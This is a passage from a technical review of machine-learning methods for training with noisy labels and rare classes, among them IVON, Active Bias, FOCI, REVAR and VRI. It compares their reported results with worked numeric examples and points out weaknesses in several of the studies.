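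Yang and colleagues compared IVON with label smoothing and with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). SAM moves the parameters a set distance in the direction that raises the loss most, then uses the gradient at that point to update the original parameters. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) introduced SAM as a general-purpose method. It is a demanding comparison because, on CIFAR-10 with randomly flipped labels, it also beat all but one of the earlier methods designed for label noise.

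The CIFAR-10 tests used a 34-layer network, and the Clothing1M test used a 50-layer one. Yang and colleagues tried several smoothing rates and SAM distances and compared IVON with the best of each.

| Dataset and noise | IVON against label smoothing | IVON against SAM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 4.3 to 7.8 points better | about equal |
| CIFAR-10, class-dependent | up to about 50 points better | better at every noise level |
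| CIFAR-100, 20% pair-flip | 9.1 points better | 13.3 points better |
| Clothing1M, natural errors | 1.0 point better | about equal |

The pair-flip result is the most impressive, because pair-flip errors are hard to average out. The advantage is specific to noisy labels. When Shen and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on clean CIFAR-100, IVON's mean parameters and stochastic gradient descent both scored 74.5%.

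IVON's lead of about 50 points is weak evidence of how well it resists wrong labels, because the baselines seem to have failed to train at all. Label smoothing and SAM scored around 10% at the second-highest noise level, which is what guessing would give with ten classes. In that test the share of wrong labels rose by five percentage points from each class to the next, and at this noise level it ran from 45% to 90%, with an average of 67.5%. About a third of the training labels were still correct, so even a network that memorised every label would probably have scored above 10%.

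Tuning may account for part of the other gaps. On CIFAR-10, IVON's learning rate declined smoothly, while the other two methods' rates dropped in two steps. Ou and Zhang's results on robust losses showed that the schedule alone can make a method look robust or vulnerable. Yang and colleagues say that IVON needs no tuning to get the right amount of smoothing, but on CIFAR-100 they tuned its learning rate and the starting value of h. Among starting values above 0.05, accuracy varied by up to 10 points, about as much as IVON's lead over label smoothing under pair-flip noise.

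On Clothing1M, the only dataset in these tests with natural label errors, IVON scores one point higher than label smoothing and is not clearly better than SAM. Yang and colleagues did not test generalised cross-entropy or any other loss designed for noisy labels, so the results do not show how IVON compares with them.

### Other explanations for the gains

Yang and colleagues did not isolate the label shift from IVON's other effects. Parameter noise also disturbs the network's features, which they say affects performance too. A direct test would train an ordinary network on the shifted labels, without parameter noise, and measure how much of the gain remained.

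Their closest experiment held the variance fixed. On CIFAR-100 with 20% and 40% symmetric noise and 20% pair-flip noise, the learned variance gave higher accuracy than every fixed variance they tried. They fixed the variance by freezing h, but IVON also divides each parameter's update by h + δ. Freezing h therefore removed the separate step size for each parameter as well as the learned variance, and either change could explain the lower accuracy.

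Research on SAM gives a reason to doubt the label-shift explanation. Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024), in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, proved that SAM increases the influence of clean examples on the gradient in logistic regression. They observed the same reweighting in neural networks, but removing it from SAM did not visibly reduce accuracy. They concluded that SAM's robustness in deep networks comes entirely from its effect on how the network's outputs respond to its parameters. The same could well be true of IVON, since its exact theory also covers only models with fixed features.

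IVON may also be robust to wrong labels because it finds flatter solutions, where small changes in the parameters barely affect the loss. Ghosh, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability*, show that variational learning reaches flatter solutions than gradient descent, and that the spread of the parameters and the number of draws per step control how flat they are. However, flatness is not an obvious explanation for this robustness. Baek and colleagues point out that SAM performs best under label noise when training stops early, long before the loss has converged to any minimum.

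### Divergence on a small network

A test from September 2026 raises doubts about IVON's reliability. Herbrich, Schlosser and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)*, trained a regression network with 83 parameters on 200 examples. They tuned IVON's settings on one dataset and applied the best ones to 20 new datasets. Training diverged on 14. On the other six, the median loss outside the range of the training inputs was 2.11, compared with 0.79 for their own method over all 20.

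Herbrich and colleagues invented the rival method, and several details weaken their comparison of it with IVON. They give the number of IVON settings they searched as 128, 160 and 54 in different places. They also describe IVON as averaging squared gradients, whereas Shen and colleagues' version multiplies the gradient by the parameter noise, so the two may not be the same algorithm. The chosen learning rate of 0.6 worked well on the dataset used for the search, where IVON beat the rival method, but evidently did not transfer.

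Herbrich and colleagues attribute the instability to the randomness of gradients from a single draw. That is plausible, and IVON can average several draws per step, though this takes more computation. The test used a tiny network and had no wrong labels, and Shen and colleagues trained much larger networks successfully. Still, the test suggests that IVON settings tuned on one problem can fail badly on another that looks similar.

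### The memory-perturbation equation

The spread of the parameters can also be used to estimate how much each training example has influenced a model, without retraining it. In *The Memory Perturbation Equation*, Nickl, Xu and colleagues (2023) start from exact Bayesian models, where the final distribution over parameters is the prior multiplied by one likelihood for each example. Dividing by an example's likelihood therefore removes that example. Many training algorithms, including Adam and gradient descent, approximate this kind of update, so Nickl and colleagues estimate the effect of removing an example by reversing its part of the latest update. For a group of examples, they add the individual effects.

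With a Gaussian distribution over the parameters and a single logit, the equation becomes

change in the logit when example i is removed ≈ vᵢ × (pᵢ − yᵢ)

where vᵢ is the variance of the example's logit due to doubt about the parameters, pᵢ is the predicted probability and yᵢ is the label. An example has a large influence if the model is both wrong about it and unsure about it. The same formula covers reweighting, since lowering an example's weight from 1 to 0.9 has about a tenth of the effect of removing it.

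In linear regression the formula is exact if v is the variance computed without the example. The five age guesses of 38, 40, 41, 43 and 70 have a mean of 46.4, so the error for the guess of 70 is 46.4 − 70 = −23.6. The mean of the other four guesses has a variance of 1/4, in units of one guess's noise variance. Multiplying the error by this variance gives −5.9, which matches the change in the mean from 46.4 to 40.5 when the guess of 70 is removed.

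Nickl and colleagues checked the equation on three image datasets by removing examples and retraining. The estimates correlated well with the true changes in the predictions. Most examples had almost no influence, and a small fraction, including some images that were possibly mislabelled or ambiguous, accounted for most of the total. Shen and colleagues computed the same quantity with IVON on ImageNet. One of the most influential pictures labelled "great white shark" showed a woman's face more prominently than the shark.

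The equation can also estimate how well a model will do on new data. Applying the predicted change to each example's logit gives roughly the prediction the model would have made without training on that example. The average loss on these adjusted predictions closely followed the test loss throughout IVON's training on ImageNet. The equivalent estimate for AdamW fell towards zero, as the training loss did.

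High influence does not reliably identify wrong labels. Suppose the mislabelled clear car has a logit variance of 0.2, because the training set contains many similar cars, and the unusual ambulance has a variance of 1.5. Their errors are 0.95 and 0.70, so their influences, error times variance, are 0.19 and 1.05. The correctly labelled ambulance has more than five times the influence of the mislabelled car because few other examples constrain the model's prediction for such a vehicle. Once the network has memorised the car's wrong label, the car's error and estimated influence are both close to zero.

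If the spread of the parameters stayed the same, weighting each example by 1/v would cancel the variance in the formula, and each example's influence would equal its error. The mislabelled car would then have more influence than the unusual ambulance. Dividing by this kind of variance mainly reduces the influence of examples that have few others like them.

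## Weights from measured disagreement between predictions

IVON maintains a distribution over the parameters throughout training. A simpler way to estimate a network's uncertainty about an example is to collect several predictions for it and measure their spread. The predictions can come from successive passes through the training data, dropout, or the members of an ensemble. Their spread estimates Var(p), the epistemic part of predictive variance, and a formula or a second network converts this estimate into a weight.

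Researchers disagree about whether uncertain examples should get more or less weight. Inverse-variance weighting gives them less influence because noisy labels carry less information. But more training can reduce epistemic uncertainty, so the network may still be able to learn from examples on which predictions disagree. Some methods for rare classes give uncertain examples more weight for this reason.

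### Active Bias

In *Active Bias*, Chang, Learned-Miller and McCallum (2017) gave more weight to high-variance examples, those that the network gets right in some passes and wrong in others. They reasoned that a network has little left to learn from an example if it always predicts the label with high confidence. If it always gets the example wrong, the example may be too hard or mislabelled.

The method logs the probability that the network gives to an example's label each time the example comes up in training, so it needs no extra predictions. If the n logged probabilities have variance V, the spread and the weight are

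s = √(V + V²/(n − 1))

w = (s + ε)/N

The second term under the root allows for error in the estimate of V. Its effect is tiny. With ten logged values, it raises a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.2004. The constant ε is the average spread s̄ over the training set, and N scales the weights to average 1, so w = ½ + s/(2s̄). An example whose predictions never change therefore keeps a weight of 0.5, and one with three times the average spread gets a weight of 2.

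Weighting begins only after a burn-in period of ordinary training. Without it, the method might emphasise mislabelled examples near a poor initial decision boundary.

Chang and colleagues justify the rule for logistic regression. In this model, the variance of p is roughly p²(1 − p)² times the variance of the logit, so for a given logit variance it is highest at p = ½. Examples near the boundary also provide the most information about the parameters, because each example adds curvature to the loss in proportion to p(1 − p). Giving these examples more weight therefore makes the parameter estimates more certain. Active learning uses the same idea to choose which examples to label. But the calculation assumes that the model describes the labels correctly, so it treats a wrong label as no less informative than a correct one.

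The rule does surprisingly well on the four photographs from the earlier tables. If their logits vary equally during training, both clear cars get a weight of 0.67, the blurred vehicle 1.40 and the unusual ambulance 1.26. The wrong label's share of the total pull falls from 43% to 28%, while the ambulance's pull rises from 0.70 to 0.88. Generalised cross-entropy reduced the wrong label's share further but also weakened the ambulance's pull.

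A second version of Active Bias replaces s with p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average logged probability. With two classes, this is the total predictive variance, so apart from the smoothing constant, the weight equals the variance, whereas inverse-variance weighting would use its reciprocal.

The table gives test errors in percent. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and in the noisy version 10% of the images have randomly reassigned labels. CoNLL 2003 and OntoNotes 5.0 test whether a model can find names in text.

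| Dataset and model | Equal weights | More weight to easy examples | More weight to hard examples | More weight to high variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional network | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Noisy MNIST, convolutional network | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, logistic regression | 62.48 | 60.88 | 63.10 | 60.61 |
| CIFAR-100, 63-layer network | 30.70 | 29.92 | 31.57 | 30.02 |
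| CoNLL 2003, convolutional network | 11.62 | 11.73 | 11.50 | 11.24 |
| OntoNotes 5.0, convolutional network | 17.80 | 18.40 | 17.65 | 17.82 |

Emphasising examples with high predictive variance helps on both clean and noisy digits, while emphasising hard examples helps on clean digits but hurts on noisy ones. The variance weighting removes a quarter of the error on the noisy digits, and it is useful when nobody knows how noisy the labels are. The other gains are small, and on CIFAR-100 favouring easy examples did just as well. Chang and colleagues report the best test error from any pass through the data, which understates the error of every method in the table.

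Another method is to draw high-variance examples more often instead of multiplying their losses. Weighting the losses generally worked better in experiments, perhaps because every example then has its predictions logged regularly.

### Boundary cases and wrong labels

Active Bias can fail when a large network is trained on a small dataset. Chang and colleagues found that if a network reaches 100% training accuracy within a few passes, the most uncertain examples are often outliers. They had to shrink their text models to avoid this.

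Active Bias can give a mislabelled example a large weight because the network's predictions for it change as the network memorises the wrong label. Suppose the network gives a photograph's wrong label probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.95 in five successive passes, a standard deviation of 0.40. A correctly labelled photograph near the boundary might have probabilities of 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4, a standard deviation of 0.13. The wrong label has three times the spread, so Active Bias gives it the larger weight and speeds up its memorisation. Chang and colleagues discard logged values that are unusually far from the average, but all ten of these would pass their test. The probability of a correct label on a rare example that the network learns late would rise in the same way, so the spread cannot distinguish such an example from a mislabelled one.

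The weight of a mislabeled example also depends on which wrong label it has. Suppose a network is given a photograph of a van, and its probabilities for "van" and "ambulance" both fluctuate between 0.3 and 0.7. If the photograph is labeled "bicycle", the probability of that label stays near zero, so its spread is tiny and the example's weight is close to 0.5. If the label is "ambulance", the spread is as large as it would be for the correct label, and Active Bias gives the mislabeled example extra weight.

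*Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?* (Shin, Ha and colleagues, 2020) trained a small network on three image datasets with 40% wrong labels and recorded each label's predicted probability over the last 15 passes. Under symmetric noise, most wrong labels had high loss and a variance near zero, so favouring either low loss or high variance would reduce their influence. Under asymmetric noise, where labels are swapped between similar classes, right and wrong labels had similar losses and only slightly different variances. Loss and variance were more informative together, because only a minority of examples with both low loss and high variance had wrong labels.

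Their method, FOCI, therefore starts from the score

√(p × Var(p))

where p is the current probability of the given label and Var(p) is the variance of its recent values. With the approximation for logistic regression, the score is proportional to p^1.5(1 − p) and peaks at p = 0.6. Active Bias treats labels with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 alike, while FOCI gives the second a score 1.5 times as high. A sigmoid then limits how much the weights can differ.

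FOCI also gives an example zero weight if its loss is high and its predicted class keeps changing, or if its predicted class is stable but disagrees with the label. To decide which losses are high, FOCI needs the noise rate or an estimate of it from cross-validation. The table shows accuracy in percent on CIFAR-100 with 40% asymmetric noise. SELFIE, an earlier method, trains on low-loss examples and relabels those with consistent predictions.

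| Network | Ordinary training | Active Bias | SELFIE | FOCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 45.3 | 50.3 | 52.8 | 59.5 |
| MobileNetV2 | 32.9 | 38.1 | 35.1 | 39.1 |
| VGG-19 | 35.4 | 31.4 | 39.3 | 43.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 29.8 | 28.2 | 32.8 | 35.9 |

Active Bias gains about five points of accuracy on the first two networks but loses accuracy on VGG-19 and ResNet-50. These two are much larger, so memorisation is a plausible cause of the loss, although Shin and colleagues did not test it. FOCI improves accuracy on all four networks, but its lead over SELFIE almost disappears when the wrong labels follow a real classifier's mistakes (57.9% against 57.8% on the DenseNet). The comparison doesn't show how much of FOCI's gain comes from the weights rather than from discarding suspect examples.

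### Learning the weights from held-out variance

Active Bias and FOCI fix the direction of the weighting in advance. Jain, Shanmugam and Shenoy (2024), in *Learning Model Uncertainty as Variance-Minimizing Instance Weights*, let held-out data determine it. Their method, REVAR, trains a second network g, which takes a photograph and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. It involves two nested optimisations:

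- The classifier minimises the training loss weighted by g.
- The weighting network g minimises the cross-entropy plus the dropout variance that the resulting classifier has on held-out examples.

The dropout variance is the average squared distance of ten dropout predictions from their mean. The network g can reduce the held-out variance only by changing which training examples the classifier learns from.

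Training a new classifier to completion after every change to g would take far too long. REVAR alternates instead. After 25 passes of ordinary training, it updates g once every 15 classifier steps:

1. Copy the classifier and take one step on the weighted training loss.
2. Measure the copy's cross-entropy and dropout variance on held-out examples.
3. Differentiate through the first step to find how each training weight affected that result, and adjust g.
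4. Continue training the real classifier with the new weights.

The derivative in the third step raises the weight of an example if the example's gradient points the same way as the gradient of the held-out objective, which means that learning from the example would also improve the held-out results.

Jain and colleagues first tested REVAR on synthetic linear regression, where they could work out good weights in advance. When label noise varied with the input, the learned weights roughly followed inverse-variance weighting. When the held-out inputs came from a shifted distribution, examples far from the training average also gained weight. A formula that adds the two effects explained 80% of the variation in REVAR's weights, compared with 62% without the variance term. REVAR also reduced the weights where a hidden feature affected the labels. Jain and colleagues note that researchers usually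 call the resulting uncertainty epistemic, but more examples with the same visible features would not remove it, so reducing the weights makes sense.

These tests suggest resolving the dispute over direction by giving uncertain examples less weight if their labels are noisy and more weight if they resemble cases the model will meet later. The variance alone doesn't show which condition holds, but held-out data can give some indication.

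On five test sets of real images, the weights mostly rose with the uncertainty of the classifier's predictions, measured by entropy, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.68. This suits Jain and colleagues' second use of g, rejecting test photographs with high scores as too uncertain to classify. But that use can conflict with weighting training examples. If g learns low weights for inputs with noisy labels, as it did in the synthetic tests, it will accept similar inputs at test time even though their labels are hard to predict.

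The label-noise results are mixed. On CIFAR-100 with 20% instance-dependent noise, REVAR reached 71.9% accuracy, compared with 70.2% for the best competing method that learns its weights, 67.1% for the method of Ren and colleagues, and 61.1% for an unweighted classifier with dropout. On Clothing1M, REVAR beat the best competing method by only 0.1 points (73.97% against 73.86%). Jain and colleagues chose datasets with instance-dependent noise, which suits a weight computed from the image alone.

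It is also unclear how much the variance term contributes under label noise. Removing it lowered REVAR's performance considerably when the task was to reject uncertain images of diabetic eye disease, but adding it to three other reweighting methods raised their scores on similar tests by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. None of these comparisons involved added label noise.

With REVAR, each pass through the data takes about 1.2 times as long as in ordinary training, and training needs 1.2 to 1.5 times as many passes. Jain and colleagues report that total training time is 1.5 times as long on average, while multiplying their figures for individual datasets gives 1.4 to 1.8. REVAR also needs a second network about half the size of the classifier, and it usually sets aside a tenth of the training data.

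### Learning corrections instead of weights

*Variational Rectification Inference for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar nested optimisation but replaces the single weight with a vector of corrections. The method, VRI, multiplies each class's logit by a separate number between 0 and 1 before computing the loss. A small network computes these numbers from the classifier's internal features and the given label, so VRI, unlike REVAR, can treat two similar photographs differently if their labels differ.

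Suppose an image clearly shows a car but is labeled "ambulance", and the network gives it logits of 3 for "car" and 0 for "ambulance". The loss gradient for each logit normally has a magnitude of 0.95. If the network multiplies both logits by 0.1 before computing the loss, the gradient for each original logit falls to 0.06. Applying the same correction to every logit therefore acts much like weighting the example. Corrections that differ between logits can weaken the training signal for one class without affecting the others, as the covariances between logits did in earlier methods.

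The correction network outputs a Gaussian distribution for each correction, and VRI samples from it during training. VRI takes a trial step on the corrected training loss, then adjusts the correction network to reduce the resulting classifier's loss on a set of examples with clean labels (1,000 images in the CIFAR tests). After training, users keep only the classifier.

An earlier method averaged the loss over random corrections in the same way, but its distribution could collapse to a point. The network then produces one fixed correction per example and loses the regularising effect of the randomness. VRI adds a penalty for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution and a prior. For a single correction with standard deviation σ₁ and a prior with standard deviation σ₂, the penalty is

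log(σ₂/σ₁) + (σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)/(2σ₂²) − ½

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the means. The first term grows without limit as σ₁ approaches zero. If the means agree and σ₂ is 1, the penalty is 1.8 at σ₁ = 0.1 and 6.4 at σ₁ = 0.001.

This argument has a gap because a third network learns the prior from the features alone, so both distributions could narrow together. The penalty would then stay small and the collapse could still happen. In practice, the size of VRI's variance stayed stable at about 3 on CIFAR-10 with 70% symmetric noise. Without the penalty, it fell to zero in some cases and accuracy dropped. Learning the prior without the label also lets the penalty discourage corrections that depend too heavily on a label that might be wrong.

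Randomness appears to help. With 40% instance-dependent noise, VRI reached 90.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 68.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 87.0% and 64.9% for a version with fixed corrections. The penalty also saves computation. In one comparison, VRI reached 90.2% with one draw per example and 2.2 minutes per pass, while the earlier method needed five draws and 7.0 minutes per pass to reach 89.9%.

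Comparisons with other methods are less consistent. VRI scored 75.2% on Clothing1M, 0.2 points above its predecessor. But on CIFAR-100 with 40% of labels flipped to one other class, ELR, a method that regularises the classifier, scored 73.7% against VRI's 67.8%. The results for symmetric noise are hard to interpret because Sun and colleagues report both 87.7% and 91.6% for VRI on CIFAR-10 under what they describe as the same 40% noise.

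When no clean labels were available, Sun and colleagues used the 1,000 training examples with the lowest losses instead. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, accuracy fell from 91.6% to 80.2%. Most of the drop came from class imbalance, since the low-loss examples belonged overwhelmingly to a few classes. Choosing equal numbers from each class restored accuracy to 91.2%.

### The variance of losses

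REVAR is designed to reduce predictive variance, which is defined for a single input. Another approach to noisy labels is designed to increase the variance of the losses across the whole dataset, which is a different quantity, so the two aims do not conflict.

Predictive variance and the variance of the losses can move in opposite directions. If a two-class model gives every photograph a probability of 0.5, predictive variance is at its maximum, but every loss is 0.69, so the variance of the losses is zero. If the model always gives the true class a probability of 0.95 and 10% of the labels are wrong, predictive variance is low, but the losses are 0.05 for correct labels and 3.00 for wrong ones, with a variance of 0.78.

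Standard statistical reasoning favours penalising the variance of losses, because the average loss over a limited sample estimates the expected loss more precisely when the losses vary less. Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need to Penalize Variance of Losses for Learning with Label Noise?*, conclude that when some labels are wrong, training should encourage a large variance instead. Networks tend to learn correct labels first, which leaves the wrong ones with the highest losses. Penalising the variance would push the network to reduce those losses by memorising the wrong labels.

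Lin, Yao and colleagues (2022), in a preprint with the same title, write the objective as the average loss minus α times the variance of the losses. Differentiating it gives each example the weight

w = 1 + 2α × (average loss − own loss)

For the four photographs, with α = 0.1, the mislabelled car gets a weight of 0.65 and the unusual ambulance 1.01. The wrong label's share of the pull on the model falls from 43% to 32%. Too large an α is risky because cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a high loss can make the weight negative. At α = 0.1, this happens once a loss exceeds the average by more than 5, and training then pushes the model away from that label.

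Lin and colleagues added the variance term to three methods that estimate how often each class is mislabeled as another. On CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise, it raised accuracy by 9.6, 2.6 and 1.5 points. With 45% pair-flip noise, the gains were 0.3, 0.2 and 1.5 points, all within the spread between runs.

A short calculation suggests why pair-flip noise is harder for this method. It assumes a ten-class problem with 45% wrong labels and a model that predicts the frequencies of the noisy labels perfectly. Under symmetric noise, a right label has a loss of 0.60 and a wrong label has a loss of 3.00, so with α = 0.1 their weights differ by 0.48. Under pair-flip noise, the losses are 0.60 and 0.80, and the weights differ by only 0.04. Lin and colleagues also used smaller values of α for pair-flip noise, which makes the difference even smaller. On the natural errors of Clothing1M, the variance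 term added between 0.4 and 1.2 points.

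## Rare classes also look uncertain

A model's prediction for an input is uncertain when the labels of similar training examples conflict, and also when there are few similar training examples. A single uncertainty score therefore rises with both label noise and rarity.

Suppose a model starts by treating every label probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, then is trained on three kinds of photograph. An unusual ambulance appears twice, correctly labelled both times. A blurred car appears 1,000 times, and labellers call it an ambulance 250 times. A clear car appears 1,000 times without errors. If a photograph gets the same label k times out of n, the model's average probability for that label is (k + 1)/(n + 2). For the correct label, this is about 0.75 for both the ambulance and the blurred car.

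| Photograph | Labels that agree | Total variance | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual ambulance | 2 of 2 | 0.188 | 0.150 | 0.0375 |
| Blurred car | 750 of 1,000 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.0002 |
| Clear car | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

Inverse-variance weighting would give a clear car about 190 times the weight of either the ambulance or the blurred car. The epistemic part of the variance is 200 times larger for the ambulance than for the blurred car. But 80% of the ambulance's variance counts as aleatoric even though its labels contain no errors, because two labels are too few to rule out noise.

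Scarcity has the same effect in real networks. Khan, Hayat and colleagues (*Striking the Right Balance with Uncertainty*, 2019) removed 90% of the training images from half of the CIFAR-10 classes and found that dropout variance was higher for the classes with fewer images.

### What a filter throws away

For example, a training set might have 900 correctly labelled head examples, 50 mislabelled examples and 50 correctly labelled tail examples. A filter then drops the 115 examples with the highest uncertainty scores.

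| Examples | Before | Dropped | After | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean head | 900 | 45 | 855 | 90% | 96.6% |
| Mislabelled | 50 | 40 | 10 | 5% | 1.1% |
| Clean tail | 50 | 30 | 20 | 5% | 2.3% |

The filter removes 80% of the wrong labels, but only 35% of the examples it drops are mislabelled. It also discards 60% of the clean tail and 5% of the clean head, so the ratio of head to tail rises from 18 to 43. Giving the 115 dropped examples a weight of 0.1 instead of removing them has much the same effect, with wrong labels making up 1.6% of the total weight and the clean tail 2.6%.

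A real filter did worse in an experiment by Cao and colleagues. They swapped 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels between cats and dogs and between trucks and cars, and made these four classes ten times rarer than the others. They then applied INCV, which repeatedly trains two networks and keeps examples with low losses. Only 19.2% of the examples it dropped had wrong labels, and 29.8% of the rare-class examples it kept were mislabelled.

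### Favouring uncertain classes

If uncertainty marks rare classes, training can use it to help them. Khan and colleagues do this by requiring a larger margin. A classifier's last layer compares a photograph's features with one vector for each class, and a smaller angle gives a higher score. Their loss multiplies the angle for the correct class by a number m. Suppose the nearest wrong class is 60 degrees away and all class vectors have the same length. Ordinary training requires the angle to the correct class to be below 60 degrees. With m = 3, it must be below 20 degrees. This pushes the decision boundary away from the class and leaves room for test examples that differ from the few in training.

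They propose m = max(1, ⌊u/2⌋), where u is the class's uncertainty and the brackets round down. But they fixed m at 3 in their experiments, so the results provide little evidence about this formula.

Khan and colleagues add a term for each example during the last ten passes through the data. The term is the probability that a wrong class would win, given uncertainty in the features. If the correct class leads by 2 on average, this probability is 2.3% when the lead has a standard deviation of 1, and 31% when it has a standard deviation of 4. The loss multiplies the correct class's score by this probability. Khan and colleagues say that an example with no uncertainty gets the ordinary loss, but their formula would reduce the correct class's score to almost zero.

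On the imbalanced CIFAR-10 set, the method reached 80.6% accuracy, compared with 76.8% for ordinary training. An existing loss with a fixed large margin achieved most of this gain without uncertainty estimates, scoring 79.4%. Using uncertainty to set its margin raised this to 79.9%. For three other margin losses, using uncertainty added 0.3 to 1.3 points.

The method can also reduce accuracy on balanced classes. Khan and colleagues predicted 40 facial attributes in photographs of celebrities and measured accuracy giving equal weight to the presence and absence of each attribute. Average accuracy was 87%, against 84% for the best earlier method. Accuracy on the rare attribute "bald" was 95% against 90%, but on "smiling", which applies to about half the photographs, it was 90% against 99%. On 1,300 pictures of skin lesions in ten classes, the smallest with 24 pictures, accuracy was 86.9%, against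 72.6% for an earlier method. The 72.6% comes from a separate paper, so a better network may account for part of the difference.

Baltaci, Oksuz and colleagues (2023), in *Class Uncertainty*, use uncertainty to replace class size in existing methods for imbalanced data. They train five networks on the same data, average their predictions for each training example and compute the entropy of the average. The mean entropy u in a class gives the weight

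w = C × u/(sum of u over all classes)

where C is the number of classes. Uncertain classes get weights above 1.

Class size is an imperfect guide to difficulty. In a version of CIFAR-100 whose largest class was 50 times the size of its smallest, three classes with 323, 66 and 12 training images had similar test errors. Class uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.92 with class test error, compared with 0.82 for class size.

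The table gives test errors in percent on a harder version, with class sizes from 500 down to 5. Ordinary training has an error of 61.5%.

| Method | Uses class size | Uses class uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Loss weights (with focal loss) | 61.4 | 58.3 |
| Margins and loss weights | 58.0 | 54.6 |
| Margins on the features | 51.9 | 51.7 |
| Sampling from the start | 66.3 | 72.5 |
| Sampling introduced gradually | 60.4 | 59.3 |
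| Sampling after ordinary training | 58.8 | 56.3 |

Class uncertainty helps in five of the six rows, although the gain for margins on the features is tiny. In the fourth row, it does much worse than no correction. Sampling all classes equally shows each image in a five-image class about 22 times as often as ordinary training does, and sampling by uncertainty shows images from the most uncertain classes even more often. The network probably memorises those few images. Introducing the sampling late avoids most of the damage, because the network first learns its features from the full data.

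Baltaci and colleagues also built a dataset with equal class sizes by combining the CIFAR-10 classes with ten classes of house-number digits, which are easier to recognise. Methods based on class size have nothing to correct in this dataset. Using uncertainty to set the margins lowered the error from 43.4% to 42.2% with 50 images per class, but raised it from 30.9% to 31.2% with 100 images per class.

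Neither paper tested these methods with added label errors, which are a weakness of class uncertainty. A prediction of 0.75 has the same entropy for the unusual ambulance and the blurred car, so a class of blurred cars would get the same extra weight as a class of unusual ambulances. The wrong labels in the class of blurred cars would then have more influence on training.

### Stronger regularisation instead of different weights

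Mislabelled examples need small weights and rare ones need large weights, so a method that cannot tell them apart may move a weight in the wrong direction. Cao and colleagues avoid this conflict by changing how smooth the model must be around each example. Their training objective is the average of

loss + λτR

where R measures how sharply the loss changes with the network's internal features, λ sets the overall strength of the penalty and τ adjusts it for the example. A strong penalty makes it harder for the network to bend its predictions around a single point. That limits the harm from a wrong label, and it also stops the network from drawing too tight a boundary around a few rare examples.

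They derive the strength for a simplified problem with one input variable and two classes:

τ = I^(3/5)/q^(2/5)

Here I is the label variance p(1 − p) and q is the density of the data near the input. The formula balances the error from too much smoothing, which flattens real structure, against the error from too little, which lets the model fit noise. It assumes the true function has about the same curvature everywhere.

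For a neural network, Cao and colleagues estimate I and q for each class. They train a first network on half the data, then use its validation error on each class for I and the size of the class for q. If one class has a tenth as many examples as another and four times the error, its penalty is about 5.8 times as strong (2.5 × 2.3). They report that the exact powers matter little as long as the penalty increases with noise and rarity.

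When the noisy CIFAR-10 classes were ten times rarer than the others, this method raised accuracy on them from 52.9% to 63.5%. A penalty of the same strength for every example raised it only to 53.9%. On the clean classes, this method barely changed accuracy, from 94.4% to 94.3%, while the uniform penalty lowered it to 92.1%.

Cao and colleagues also tested what happens when the estimates are wrong. They used a version of CIFAR-10 with equal class sizes and the same swapped labels, and replaced each method's values with random or inverted ones. The table gives accuracy on the noisy classes, where ordinary training scores 68.6%. The loss weights come from MW-Net, which learns them using a small held-out set.

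| Values used | Loss weights | Penalty strengths |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 75.0 | 80.7 |
| Random | 62.1 | 74.8 |
| Inverted | 13.1 | 73.2 |

Inverting the loss weights severely hurts the network's performance, but a network trained with inverted penalties still does better than one trained normally. This is the best argument for using regularisation when nobody knows whether an uncertain class is noisy or just rare.

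The method also did well on web images. On the first 50 classes of WebVision, it reached 75.5%, compared with 65.2% for INCV and 62.5% for ordinary training. On the full dataset, it reached 75.0%, compared with 69.7% for ordinary training. In a separate test on the smaller set, the best uniform penalty raised validation accuracy from 59.4% to 65.8% but lowered training accuracy by four points. The adaptive penalty raised validation accuracy to 69.2% without lowering training accuracy.

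### Separate uses for the two kinds of uncertainty

In principle, the epistemic part can identify examples that need more training, and the aleatoric part can identify unreliable labels. *Disentangling Hardness from Noise* (Ding, Xue and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to aerial and satellite images, where clouds and low resolution make some images ambiguous and some types of object are rare.

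Their network outputs a positive number α for each class, which works like a count of supporting examples plus one. With K classes and a total S of these numbers, the predicted probability of a class is α/S and the epistemic uncertainty is K/S. The example's weight is

w = (2K/S)^σ, with σ = 3

If the network's counts matched the first table exactly, the unusual ambulance would have K/S = 2/4 and a weight of 1. The blurred car and the clear car would both have K/S = 2/1,002 and a weight close to zero. The weight therefore depends on how much evidence the network has, whether or not that evidence conflicts.

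The method handles ambiguity by softening the label. Label smoothing normally moves the same share ε of every label's probability. Ding and colleagues set ε to 0.2 and multiply it by sigmoid(A), where A is the aleatoric uncertainty, measured by entropy.

This adjusts the labels only slightly. Entropy is never negative, so the sigmoid is never below one half. With 23 classes, the smoothing share ranges from 0.10 for a perfectly clear image to 0.19 for the most ambiguous one, so even a worthless label keeps 82% of the target probability.

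The separation is also incomplete. For an example with no evidence, every α is 1. With 23 classes, under their formulas, 87% of the uncertainty then counts as aleatoric and the smoothing share is 0.19. A rare image that the network has not learned yet therefore gets a high weight and a label almost as soft as that of a completely ambiguous image.

The table compares the method's average accuracy, in percent, with that of two other methods for imbalanced data. SADE combines several specialised classifiers, and TGN generates extra training images from text.

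| Dataset | SADE, head | SADE, tail | TGN, head | TGN, tail | Two uncertainties, head | Two uncertainties, tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
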